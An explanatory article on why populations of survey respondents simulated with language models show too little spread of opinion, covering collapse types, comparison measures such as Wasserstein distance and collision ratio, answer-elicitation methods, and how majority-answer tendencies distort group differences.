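# Why populations simulated with language models lose their spread of opinion

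## What a simulated public is and how its opinions collapse

A simulated public, or *simulated population*, is a group of artificial survey respondents or discussion partners that a language model plays in place of real people. To make one, a researcher describes a person to the model in a few lines, asks for that person's opinion on an issue, and repeats this with hundreds or thousands of other descriptions. The *opinion distribution* is the share of the simulated population that holds each position. This distribution is often too narrow. The artificial people agree with each other more than real people do, or they divide into camps, with everyone in a camp giving nearly the same answer.

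Market researchers have taken up the method quickly. *Aplaud* (2026), a paper on predicting individual people's survey answers, reports that the survey company Qualtrics promotes synthetic answers as a substitute for human ones, and that YouGov and Kantar now offer them too. The start-up Aaru, recently valued at $1 billion, works for the consulting firm EY and for McDonald's, according to *AI polls are fake polls*, an article in the forecaster Nate Silver's newsletter, Silver Bulletin. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported Aaru's finding that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, without mentioning that the respondents were language models. The method is also being promoted to political campaigns, and *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) discusses focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters.

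Simulated publics are unreliable for many of these uses if their spread of opinion is wrong. A campaign that tests a slogan wants to know whom it will anger, and it can't learn this from a simulated public that lacks the angry minority. Social scientists who use simulated answers to plan a human experiment will recruit too few people if those answers vary too little. The number of participants they need to detect a given change in average opinion grows with the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far answers lie from their average. If the simulated answers have half the real standard deviation, the researchers will plan for only a quarter of the participants they need.

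### From next words to opinions

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. In an example from *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a model given the text "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

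The probability of each possible next word depends on all the text before it. For example, "home" is likely after "Can you come" but unlikely after "Can you eat", where "bananas" is likely. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the source of this example, bases a method of simulating survey respondents on this dependence. Putting a description of a person before a survey question changes the probabilities of the possible answers.

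*Temperature* is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose a model gives 70% to "agree" and 30% to "disagree". At a temperature of 1, nothing changes. At 0.5 the split becomes 84 to 16, and at 2 it becomes 60 to 40. Close to 0, the software almost always picks "agree", so the simulated public loses the 30% who would have disagreed. A high temperature brings disagreement back, but only by making answers more random for every person the model plays.

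After its initial training on ordinary text, a model can only continue text. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant by first training it on example answers to instructions and then raising the probability of the kinds of answer people prefer.

A *persona* is a description of the person the model should play. Argyle and colleagues wrote theirs in the first person, with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white." Others write a profile. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drew on 26 attributes, including hobbies and physical appearance as well as the usual age, gender, country and political ideology.

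### Respondents prompted one at a time

Argyle and colleagues coined the term *silicon sampling* for the simpler of the two common set-ups. They started from a difficulty with the training data. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of any country, so a model's answers without a persona will not reflect a country's opinions either. Their way round it uses an identity from probability theory:

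P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B)

Here V is a vote (or any other answer), B is a backstory, and the sum runs over all backstories. P(B), the share of the population with a given backstory, comes from a nationally representative survey, in their case the American National Election Studies. The model supplies only P(V | B), the probability of each answer from a person with that backstory.

To simulate one respondent, the researchers take a participant in the human survey and turn the person's recorded ideology, party, race, gender, income and age into a short backstory. They end the text with the start of an answer, which the model then continues. In one test, the answer began a list of four words describing supporters of the Democratic Party, and the model, simulating a strong Republican, continued it with "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". A script extracts and stores the words, and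 the researchers move on to the next participant. For a multiple-choice question, the prompt lists the options and the script counts how often the model picks each one. No simulated respondent sees another's answers.

The formula works only if the model gets P(V | B) right, as Argyle and colleagues point out. Real people who share a backstory still disagree, so the model has the difficult task of reproducing a range of answers for each persona. If it gives the same answer every time it plays a middle-aged white Republican man, the sample loses all the disagreement among such men, however carefully the researchers chose their personas. Variety in a silicon sample can come only from differences between personas or from the random draw for each persona.

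### Agents who read each other's messages

In the other set-up, the simulated people talk to each other. This approach grew out of *opinion dynamics*, the study of how views spread through a group. Classical models represent each person's opinion as a number and update it with an equation. In the DeGroot model, for instance, people repeatedly move to a weighted average of their neighbours' opinions, and a connected group ends in consensus. *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) replaced the numbers with text and the equation with a language model.

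The researchers set up ten agents, each with a persona that included a name, an occupation, a political leaning and a starting opinion. Opinions ran from −2 (strongly negative) to +2 (strongly positive), and in most runs two agents started at each of the five positions. In every round, the software picked two agents at random. One wrote a tweet about the topic, such as the claim that global warming is a conspiracy, and the other read it and responded in words. A separate language model converted this response into a number on the scale, which became the reader's new opinion. The software then added the exchange to both agents' memories, which were text included in their later prompts. In one version the memory was a growing log, and in another the agent kept condensing it into a summary. After 100 rounds, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten opinions.

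Other designs change who hears whom. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Akbar, Platnick and colleagues, 2026), each of 20 agents speaks once per round to all the others.

Loss of spread means something different in a simulated discussion than in a silicon sample, where the model itself produces the spread. In a discussion, the researchers write the initial spread into the personas. If the agents end up close together, they lost their differences along the way, through the conversation or by drifting back to an opinion that the model tends to produce anyway.

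### What real opinion looks like

Answers to many survey questions form a single peak. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated respondents, includes an item that 30 people answered: eight chose 1, thirteen chose 2, eight chose 3 and one chose 4. Although 2 was the clear favourite, 17 of the 30 people chose something else. The average was 2.07 and the standard deviation 0.83.

Opinion can also be skewed, with most answers towards one end and fewer at the other. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked Americans how they would react on learning that AI had a part in a speech, a song or a news article. The answers leaned negative in all seven scenarios, but many people expressed no opinion in either direction, so the distribution also had a large middle. Answers to questions about divisive politicians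 tend to have two peaks. During Donald Trump's first term, most Americans told pollsters that they either strongly approved or strongly disapproved of the president, and few chose the milder options.

And distributions move. George W. Bush's approval rating jumped within days of the attacks of September 11, 2001, and sank over the following years.

Researchers use "polarised" in at least three senses. If 100 people answer on a five-point scale and 20 choose each answer, the standard deviation is 1.4. If 50 choose "oppose" and 50 choose "support", it is only 1.0, though this second public has two peaks and an empty centre. The first public is therefore more polarised if the word means spread, but the second is more polarised if it means having two peaks. The third sense is disagreement between groups, such as political parties. The second public is polarised in this sense if the opponents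 all belong to one party and the supporters to the other, but not if each party is split evenly, even though the overall distribution is the same in both cases.

Xiao and colleagues use "polarized" in the group sense, to mean that groups are far apart. In their personality tests, the models that followed their personas most faithfully produced gaps between high-trait and low-trait personas several times larger than the gaps psychologists find between groups of people. These populations still used fewer of the available answers than humans did, so a simulated public can be both too polarized and too uniform.

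### How the simulated version goes wrong

A simulated opinion distribution has *collapsed* when it covers fewer positions than the human distribution it should match. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways this can happen to a public of 100 people.

| | Strongly oppose | Oppose | Neutral | Support | Strongly support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | 15 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Neutral collapse | 0 | 4 | 92 | 4 | 0 |
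| One-sided collapse | 0 | 0 | 6 | 82 | 12 |
| Stereotyped split | 48 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 48 |

In a *neutral collapse*, the population's answers bunch in the middle of the scale. Xiao and colleagues found this on one socially sensitive question, where the most conservative and most liberal personas simulated with the model Qwen3-32B clustered on the same middle rating. The average can still be exactly right, as it is in the table, so checking averages will not catch the problem.

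In a *one-sided collapse*, the population gathers on one side of the issue. The agents of Chuang and colleagues tended to reject false claims whatever persona they had. This is a good trait in an assistant, but it makes the agents useless for studying people who believe in conspiracies. The direction in which opinions shift can vary within a single project. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025), the simulated supporters of two political coalitions moved to neutral on nuclear energy. In another case, one of these coalitions moved to full approval while the rest stayed where they were.

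A *stereotyped split* is harder to spot. The population divides into camps, and the people within each camp give nearly uniform answers. The standard deviation in the last row of the table is 2.0, against 1.3 for the real public, so anyone who looked only at that number would conclude that the simulation had too much variety. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes simulated people as following "the party line", which real people often don't do. The pollster Natalie Jackson, in an interview with Silver Bulletin, pointed to people in Arizona and Nevada who in 2024 voted both for Trump and for expanding abortion rights. A persona that takes all its opinions from its party label will never vote that way.

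Sources disagree about how common the stereotyped split is. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports Pew's finding that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. Silver Bulletin reads the academic literature as showing that the differences come out too small, for example between Democrats and Republicans. Both can be true. When Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, the models compressed group differences on some topics and exaggerated them on others. Their answers for particular groups were less accurate than assigning every group the survey's overall average. The choice of model also matters, at least once agents start talking. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in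 LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026), the same discussion protocol led to consensus with some models and to lasting or growing division with others.

*Failure to shift* is a separate fault, since a distribution can have the right width and still be out of date. A language model's training data ends at some date, and the model has no information about later events unless someone puts it into the prompt. Barolo notes that GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with training data that stopped in September 2024. If a group of voters changed its mind in between, a persona from that group would keep giving the old answer. Nate Silver makes this objection in a comment on the Silver Bulletin article and concludes that a campaign should spend its money on reaching such voters directly. Aaru tries to solve the problem by giving its agents the news that people like them would probably consume, but the model still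 has to predict how people reacted to that news.

The literature has no settled names for these failures. The most general label is *mode collapse*, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common answer. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) applies it to survey answers that coincide more often than human answers do. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses the variant "modal collapse" and counts the questions on which a model gave only one response. Akbar and colleagues use *consensus collapse* for a population that converges on the model's own bias despite its personas. Other authors prefer "diversity collapse" or "over-smoothing". The *persona collapse* of Xiao and colleagues is broader than a collapse of opinion, because they also look for it in personality tests and in how simulated people introduce themselves.

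## Measuring whether a simulated population is too narrow

To show that a simulated population is too narrow, researchers need human answers to the same question and a measure that compares the two distributions. Several such measures exist, and they can give conflicting results for the same population because none of them captures every difference between the distributions.

The table compares them on one invented case, in which a hundred people place themselves on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support). Forty choose −2, ten choose −1, nobody chooses 0, ten choose +1 and forty choose +2. The four simulated populations listed below should match this distribution but don't.

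| Population | Mean | Standard deviation | Spread ratio | Wasserstein-1 distance | Collision ratio | Bimodality coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (40, 10, 0, 10, 40) | 0 | 1.84 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Everyone at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.94 | undefined |
| Everyone at +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.94 | undefined |
| Even spread (20 at each position) | 0 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
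| Half at −1, half at +1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 1.47 | 1.00 |

### Mean and spread ratio

If p(x) is the share of the population at position x, the mean and standard deviation are

μ = Σ x · p(x)

σ = √( Σ (x − μ)² · p(x) )

and the *spread ratio* is the simulated σ divided by the human σ. In the human population, 80 people stand two steps from the mean and 20 stand one step from it. The average squared distance is therefore 3.4, and its square root is 1.84. In the last population everyone stands one step from the mean, so σ is 1 and the spread ratio is 0.54.

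Three of the four bad simulations get the mean exactly right, so checking the mean alone reveals very little. *Beyond Averages* (2026), which compares simulated and human survey answers, gives a real example. On questions that asked for a quantity, the models' averages looked good, but their distributions were further from the human ones than a simple baseline's were.

The spread ratio detects both total collapses but can't distinguish between them. It also misses the stereotyped split, as the earlier table of invented publics showed.

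### Wasserstein-1 distance

The *Wasserstein-1 distance* is the average number of steps that people would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, by the shortest route. On a scale with equal steps, it is

W = Σ | F_sim(k) − F_human(k) |

where F(k) is the share of people at position k or below, and the sum runs over every position except the last. For the even spread, the human shares add up to 40, 50, 50 and 60%, and the simulated ones to 20, 40, 60 and 80%. The gaps are 20, 10, 10 and 20 points, which makes 0.6 steps. Some researchers divide the result by the number of steps on the scale so that it always lies between 0 and 1.

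If a simulation puts everyone at 0, 80 people must move two steps and 20 must move one, for an average of 1.8. If it puts everyone at +1, 40 people must move three steps, 10 must move two, 40 must move one and 10 can stay where they are, which also averages 1.8. Neutral and one-sided collapse therefore get the same distance, and only the mean separates them. The distance also doesn't show whether a simulation is too narrow or too wide.

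Two samples of real people will also differ somewhat by chance. To allow for this, *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) repeatedly drew a third of its human respondents and measured how closely these subsamples matched the human data. A simulation can't reasonably be expected to match the data more closely than the subsamples do.

### Collision ratio

The *collision probability* is the chance that two people picked at random give the same answer:

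C = Σ p(x)²

For the human population, C is 0.16 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.34. For a simulated population in which everyone agrees, C is 1, so the *collision ratio*, the simulated C divided by the human C, is 2.94. The inverse of C can be read as the effective number of answers. It is about 2.9 for the human population, 5 for the even spread and 2 for the two-camp population.

With few human respondents, squaring the shares overstates C because it counts each person as agreeing with themselves. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* instead uses the share of pairs of different respondents who agree. For the 30 people in the first section who split 8, 13, 8 and 1, this method gives 0.31 rather than 0.33.

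The collision ratio detects the stereotyped split that the spread ratio missed. It is 2.2 for the split public in the earlier table, which has 48 people at each end. But the collision ratio ignores where the answers are on the scale. If the human shares in the main example are shuffled to 0, 10, 40, 40 and 10, the ratio is still 1, although two opposed extremes have become a moderate majority. The two measures disagree about the even spread, which is too varied by its collision ratio of 0.59 and too narrow by its spread ratio of 0.77. Both are correct, because this population uses more positions than the human one and has fewer people at the ends. A generalised version of the collision measure counts similar answers as partial matches, so it can also be used on free text.

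### Bimodality coefficient

The *bimodality coefficient* is meant to detect two peaks:

BC = (skewness² + 1) / kurtosis

Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and equals the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by σ³. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of that deviation divided by σ⁴, and it is high when a few answers lie far from the rest. Its lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when half the population is at one point and half at another. The two-camp population therefore has the maximum coefficient, 1.00, compared with 0.89 for the human public, even though its camps are only half as far apart as the human extremes. The coefficient is undefined for the two completely collapsed populations because their σ is zero.

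Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, warn about several pitfalls in using the coefficient. Researchers usually take a value above 5/9, or about 0.56, as a sign of two peaks, because a flat distribution on a continuous scale scores 5/9. But skewness also raises the coefficient. A public that splits 70, 20, 6, 3 and 1 percent scores 0.73 despite having a single peak at one end. On a five-point scale, even a flat distribution scores 0.59 and passes the threshold. Many programs also report kurtosis minus 3, and using that number in the formula would give the human population a score of −0.53.

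Pfister and colleagues suggest also running the *dip test*, which measures how far a distribution is from the nearest one with a single peak. If the two results disagree, they recommend looking at the histogram.

### Differences between groups

A simulated population can score perfectly on all of these measures even when the answers of every group in it are wrong. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three imaginary models that all reproduce the overall distribution exactly. One gives every group the same distribution of answers, another exaggerates the differences between groups, and a third gets the size of the differences right but swaps the answers of two groups.

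Two extra measures use the Wasserstein distance between each pair of groups. The first divides the median distance between simulated groups by the median distance between human groups. A value below 1 means the simulated groups typically differ less than the human groups do. The second is a rank correlation, which shows whether the groups that are far apart in the survey are also far apart in the simulation.

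Da Silva and colleagues tested these on up to 687 demographic groups from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. The median score was 0.83 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match to each group's answers, but the median rank correlation was only 0.06. As in Ratto's comparison, the models rarely did better than a baseline that gives every group the survey's average distribution. The baseline was at least as accurate as the models in 157 of 164 tests. A low average distance from human groups is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell the groups apart.

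### Why exact matches reward collapse

Many evaluations simulate each survey participant and count how often the simulated answer matches the real one, without comparing the distributions of answers. This score, *accuracy*, favours models that have collapsed.

Suppose the personas contain nothing relevant to the question, and the human answers are again 40, 10, 0, 10 and 40. A model that always answers +2 is right about 40% of the people. A perfect simulation would draw its answers from the human distribution, so it would be right about a person at +2 with probability 0.4, a person at +1 with probability 0.1, and so on. Averaged over everyone, its accuracy would be Σ p(x)², the human collision probability, which is 34%. The perfect simulation therefore scores lower than one in which everybody agrees. The gap can be much larger. If one of eight options has 30% support and the others have 10%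 each, a model that always picks the most popular option scores 30% and the perfect simulation scores 16%.

Better personas reduce this problem but don't remove it. Ahnert and colleagues list some of the hardest people to predict in the American election survey of 2016. One was an extremely conservative, strong Republican from Texas who voted for Hillary Clinton. A realistic simulated electorate has to contain a few people like this. But if a model predicts that some Texan Republicans will vote for Clinton, they will usually be the wrong ones, and each mistake lowers its accuracy.

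Some evaluators score only a model's most probable answer. Wang, Chen and Wen (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation*, prove that this gives a perfect model and a fully collapsed one the same score whenever their most probable answers match. If the one answer on record isn't the person's most likely one, a model that puts all its probability on that answer scores higher than the perfect model. Asking each person the same question many times would fix this in principle, but surveys normally ask only once.

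In practice, too, a model can reproduce a distribution well without being good at predicting individuals. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), language models at best matched simple methods such as logistic regression at predicting individual answers. Yet some of the same models came very close to the human distribution on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, when asked for it directly.

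### Reading an opinion from a model

Every measure above needs a position on a scale for each simulated person, but a language model produces text. The method of converting that text into a position can create a collapse in the spread of opinion or hide one.

The simplest method is to make the model choose one of the survey's answer options. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 57 surveys about personal care products, in which 9,300 real consumers had rated how likely they were to buy on a scale from 1 to 5. Most real consumers answered 4 or 5, while the simulated consumers mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5.

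The researchers, who work for a consultancy and for Colgate-Palmolive, then let the same models reply in a sentence or two. They turned each reply into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each rating. They divided each reply among the five ratings, giving more weight to ratings whose statements were closer to the reply. They scored the match with the human distribution as 1 minus the largest gap between the two distributions' cumulative shares. For GPT-4o, this score rose from 0.26 to 0.88.

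Maier and colleagues conclude that the narrow distributions came from how the question was asked, not from the models. That is probably right about the pile-up at 3, but some of the new width may come from the method, which divides each reply among several ratings. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Vera Pichardo, 2026) gives an example in which the similarities between a reply and the five reference statements all lay between 0.81 and 0.90. Turning such numbers directly into probabilities gives an almost flat distribution, so the width of the result depends on how the researcher rescales them. A close match with the human distribution also doesn't guarantee that a model can tell which products people like. When Maier and colleagues removed the demographic details from the prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the match was excellent, at 0.91, but the correlation with human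 ratings of the products fell from 92% of the achievable maximum to 50%.

A second language model can also act as a *classifier* and rate free text on the scale, as in the discussions that Chuang and colleagues simulated. When Maier and colleagues tried this, GPT-4o reached 0.72, but they had to give it examples of which statements deserve which rating, or the distribution became narrow again. Vera Pichardo found that the errors of a language model classifier had about a quarter of the variance of the errors from embeddings. More accurate classifiers also have less variable errors, and the language models were more accurate in these tests, so the lower variance doesn't mean that they narrow opinion.

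#### Token probabilities and stated distributions

Researchers with access to a model's token probabilities don't need to sample answers. They can read the probability that the answer's first token is "A", "B" and so on, which gives the whole distribution. But if they record only the most probable option, a persona split 55 to 45 between two answers looks as if it always picks the same one.

A model's first-token probabilities may not reflect its written answer, since it can begin with "Sure" or refuse to answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable first-token option with the written answer on 414 opinion questions. The two differed in 66% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, often because the model refused in its text, and in 13% for the largest. But when the prompt contained a formatting example that ended in "Answer: C", the first-token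 method picked C for the largest model about 85% of the time, while its written answers were much more evenly distributed. Measuring only the probabilities would have made the model's answers look much narrower than they were.

Token probabilities are a problem with more than just older models. Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting answers from ten newer models, using 32 million simulated responses, and advise against token probabilities. With some current models, the method isn't possible. When da Silva and colleagues requested the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-5.6 Terra, none of the valid answers was among them. They also found that the choice between token probabilities and written answers can affect whether a model seems to flatten or exaggerate the differences between groups.

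In the comparison by Ahnert and colleagues, the best method for matching groups was to ask the model to state, for each persona, a probability for every option. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) shows how much difference this can make when people may tick several options. It tested 128 combinations of a model and an answer option, with panels of up to 500 personas. When the personas ticked boxes, 66 of the 128 combinations had no persona who chose the option. With two of five models, no persona reported visiting an emergency room, though 22% of real respondents had. When the same personas stated probabilities, no option came out at zero.

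Doudkin points out that this is partly automatic, because an average of probabilities is above zero if even one persona gives the option a small chance. A persona could state 70, 20, 5 and 5% and still tick the first box every time. The stated probabilities can also be far too high. On a German question that allowed at most two choices, two models gave probabilities that added up to more than six choices per person. Doudkin's most awkward finding for the method is that the personas may not be needed. When he asked the models directly what share of the population would choose each option, the average error was 6.3 percentage points, against 12.4 for the panels that ticked boxes. So a good match with published totals doesn't prove that a model has simulated individual people.

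#### Scales with reversed items

Psychologists often measure an attitude by averaging people's answers to several statements. Some of the statements are *reversed*, so that agreeing with them counts against the position. This protects against agreement bias, the tendency to agree with any statement. If a survey has only one statement, such as "The government should subsidise electric cars", a simulated population that agrees with everything will seem to have collapsed into support for subsidies. If half the statements are reversed, the same population's answers cancel out to a score of exactly 0. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* uses a six-item scale balanced in this way.

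The false support is gone, but the population now looks neutral, so researchers still have to check the answers to individual items. Truly neutral respondents choose the middle option on each item, while yes-sayers agree with statements that contradict each other.

Language models may not share people's bias towards agreeing. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, rephrased thousands of two-option questions as yes/no questions. In English, all five models he tested leaned towards "no". Four of them did so even when he asked whether they disagreed, where "no" means agreement. His questions were about legal texts, so the size of the effect may differ for opinions. But the result suggests that a balanced scale should vary the wording of the question as well as the direction of the statements.

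### What decides the size of the gap

Even with a sound way of reading opinions, a model's answers can coincide more or less often than human ones. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han work out what determines the difference. They consider a model that learns a population's answers from a limited sample, and imagine repeating the training many times with a fresh sample each time. Averaged over these runs, for one question and one persona,

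C(model) − C(human) = variance + squared bias + alignment

*Variance* is how much the model's probabilities differ from run to run. It always makes the population look narrower. Suppose the human split is 50–50, and the model learns 70–30 in half the runs and 30–70 in the other half. The average across runs is right, but each run has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.50.

*Bias* is the error that remains after averaging over the runs. If b(x) is the model's average probability for answer x minus the human share p(x), then squared bias is Σ b(x)², which also can't be negative. *Alignment* is 2 Σ p(x) · b(x), which is positive if the model's errors mostly add probability to popular answers and negative if they mostly add it to rare ones.

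If people split 90–10 on a question, their collision probability is 0.82. A model that always gives 100–0 has collapsed. Its squared bias of 0.02 and alignment of +0.16 bring the total to 1. A model that always gives 50–50 is too varied. Its squared bias is 0.32, but its alignment is −0.64, so the total falls to 0.50.

So learning from limited data doesn't have to cause collapse, although two of the three terms push toward it. The researchers checked this by training thousands of small models on artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew. Models that started from random settings were too varied with very little data and too narrow at most larger sample sizes.

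Their second result limits how big the gap can be:

| C(model) − C(human) | ≤ √KL

KL stands for the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the human distribution to the model's. It measures how much lower the log probability of a human answer is, on average, under the model than under the human distribution. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

The proof treats a collision as an event defined on a pair of answers. The probability of any such event can differ between humans and the model by at most the *total variation distance* between their distributions of pairs, which is defined as the largest difference over all possible events. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by the square root of half the KL divergence between those distributions. The divergence for two independent answers is twice that for one, so the bound is the square root of the KL divergence for a single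 answer.

If a model's KL divergence is 0.01, its collision probability is therefore within 0.1 of the human one. The bound is loose at larger divergences. For the even spread in the main example, the divergence is 0.42, which allows a gap of 0.64, but the real gap is 0.14. If a model gives zero probability to an answer that some people choose, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless.

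The bound shows that language models need not always be too narrow. If more training on human answers brings a model close enough to the human distribution, its diversity must also approach the human level, and the researchers' experiments with real surveys showed movement in this direction. The bound gives no such guarantee for training with a different target, such as the answers that users prefer.

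## How separately prompted respondents lose their spread

Opinions in a silicon sample vary too little even though no simulated respondent sees another's answers, so conversation can't be the cause. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play real participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and rate how warmly they felt towards various groups. The simulated ratings varied less than the real ones. They also changed with small differences in the prompt's wording, and the same prompt gave significantly different results over three months. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) found too little variety within demographic groups, and they warn in their paper's title that language models can "harmfully misportray and flatten" them.

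### One answer per persona

Real people who fit the same description disagree, and the same person may answer a question differently on another day, depending on what comes to mind. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) explains that a silicon sample would match this variation only if each simulated respondent were a random draw from all the people who fit the persona. Simulated answers would then be about as predictable from the persona as real answers are. In practice they are often much more predictable, because the model tends to give each persona the answer most typical of its description.

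An example shows what this does to the spread. Suppose a public consists of two equal groups who answer on a scale from −2 to +2. In one group, 28% choose +2, 36% choose +1, 26% choose 0, 8% choose −1 and 2% choose −2, so the mean is +0.8 and the standard deviation is 1. The other group is the mirror image, with a mean of −0.8. The variance of the whole public (the square of its standard deviation) has two parts:

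total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means = 1 + 0.8² = 1.64

The standard deviation of the whole public is the square root of this, 1.28.

Now suppose a model gives everyone their own group's most common answer. Half the simulated public answers +1 and the other half −1, although only 36% of each group holds the view assigned to it. There is no variance within groups, and the overall standard deviation is 1. If the model instead caricatures each group, it may put everyone at +2 or −2, which raises the standard deviation to 2.

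The model may also ignore the group and give everyone the most common answer in the public as a whole. That answer is 0, chosen by 26%, ahead of +1 and −1 at 22% each. The simulated answers then have a standard deviation of 0.

| Population | Variance within groups | Variance of group means | Standard deviation | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real public | 1 | 0.64 | 1.28 | 1 |
| Everyone at +1 or −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
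| Everyone at +2 or −2 | 0 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.56 |
| Everyone at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Giving each persona its most typical answer can therefore cause either a stereotyped split or a neutral collapse, depending on how much the persona changes that answer. The split is misleading here because the real public's answers form a single peak in the middle, and a tenth of each group is on the other group's side.

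Errors in the two parts of the variance can also cancel out. If the model put everyone in one group at +1.28 and everyone in the other at −1.28, the spread ratio would be 1, even though nobody disagreed within either group.

### Answers that disappear

On a yes-or-no question, the same tendency can eliminate one of the answers. Suppose 15% of younger people and 30% of older people have recently visited an emergency room. Most people in both groups would answer "no", so a model that always gives the typical answer will simulate a public in which nobody has visited one recently.

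This may explain why nobody in two of Doudkin's panels, described in the previous section, reported an emergency room visit, although 22% of real respondents did. On a German question about important issues, nobody in two of the three models' panels named immigration, which 23% of real respondents chose, and nobody in any of the three named government debt, which 12% chose. Across all six of Doudkin's survey questions, in 100 of the 206 combinations of model and option, either every persona chose the option or none did.

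Some of the empty options could be due to chance. Only 3.7% of the real respondents had got married, and none of the models produced a persona who had. Each persona consisted of four attributes, such as gender, age band, region and education, so a panel of 500 contained only 57 to 120 different descriptions. A random sample of 57 people has about a 12% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 3.7% of the population. The chance of including nobody who had visited an emergency room is less than one in a million.

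Doudkin also found that repeated draws from the same description gave nearly the same answers, even at a temperature of 1. Random sampling therefore produced very little disagreement among simulated respondents who shared a persona.

Rewording the prompt did not change the number of options that nobody chose. The original prompt told the model to answer "based on what is typical and plausible" for someone with the persona's characteristics. That sounds like a request for the most typical answer, so it could have caused the problem. Doudkin tested this by removing the phrase in one version and asking for a single randomly drawn person in another. Doudkin has a commercial interest in simulated panels, but these results are unlikely to help sell them.

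Simulated populations can also lose their "Don't know" answers. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports a test by Verasight, a polling company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in finding that models can't replace them. One question asked whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes. The model got the leading side wrong, overstated support for both sides, and produced almost no "Don't know" answers. The question had no obvious party line, and on many such questions a large share of the public is unsure.

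### Why group differences can grow or vanish

Giving each persona its group's majority answer could either exaggerate the differences between groups or make them too small. The first section described a disagreement over which of the two happens in simulated publics.

Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men support a policy. If every persona gives the majority answer for its sex, the simulated figures are 100% and 0%, and a gap of 10 percentage points becomes one of 100. But if 90% of women and 55% of men support the policy, every persona supports it, and a gap of 35 points disappears. The simulated gap depends only on whether the two groups have different majorities. Real models rarely collapse this completely, but a weaker tendency toward the majority answer would distort the gaps in the same directions.

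This could explain how the Pew Research Center found both exaggerated group differences and nearly universal answers in the same study (Smith, 2026). Pew's researchers compared high-quality opinion polls with surveys of *digital twins*, simulated versions of individual people based on information from their profiles. In the study's overview, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Verasight's model had similar trouble. Its estimates for Black and Hispanic respondents were off by about 15 points on average, and its errors for some small groups reached 30 points. It also simulated about 20% of the people who disapproved of Trump as approving of him.

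Ratto compared three models with American and Canadian surveys on health, employment, crime, politics, technology use, education and values. The models sometimes erased group differences in people's experiences, such as access to services, and exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on other questions. They rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Across all questions, they were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

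The majority-answer explanation can't account for all of this. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. If they had all given the group's most common answer, they would have made the same mistake, so some of them must also be wrong about what is typical. *Plausible but Not Valid* gives more direct evidence of such errors. It changed one demographic detail of a persona at a time and found that the models reacted to every detail they received, including in ways that the human data did not support. A simulated public can therefore have differences between groups that don't exist in the real one.

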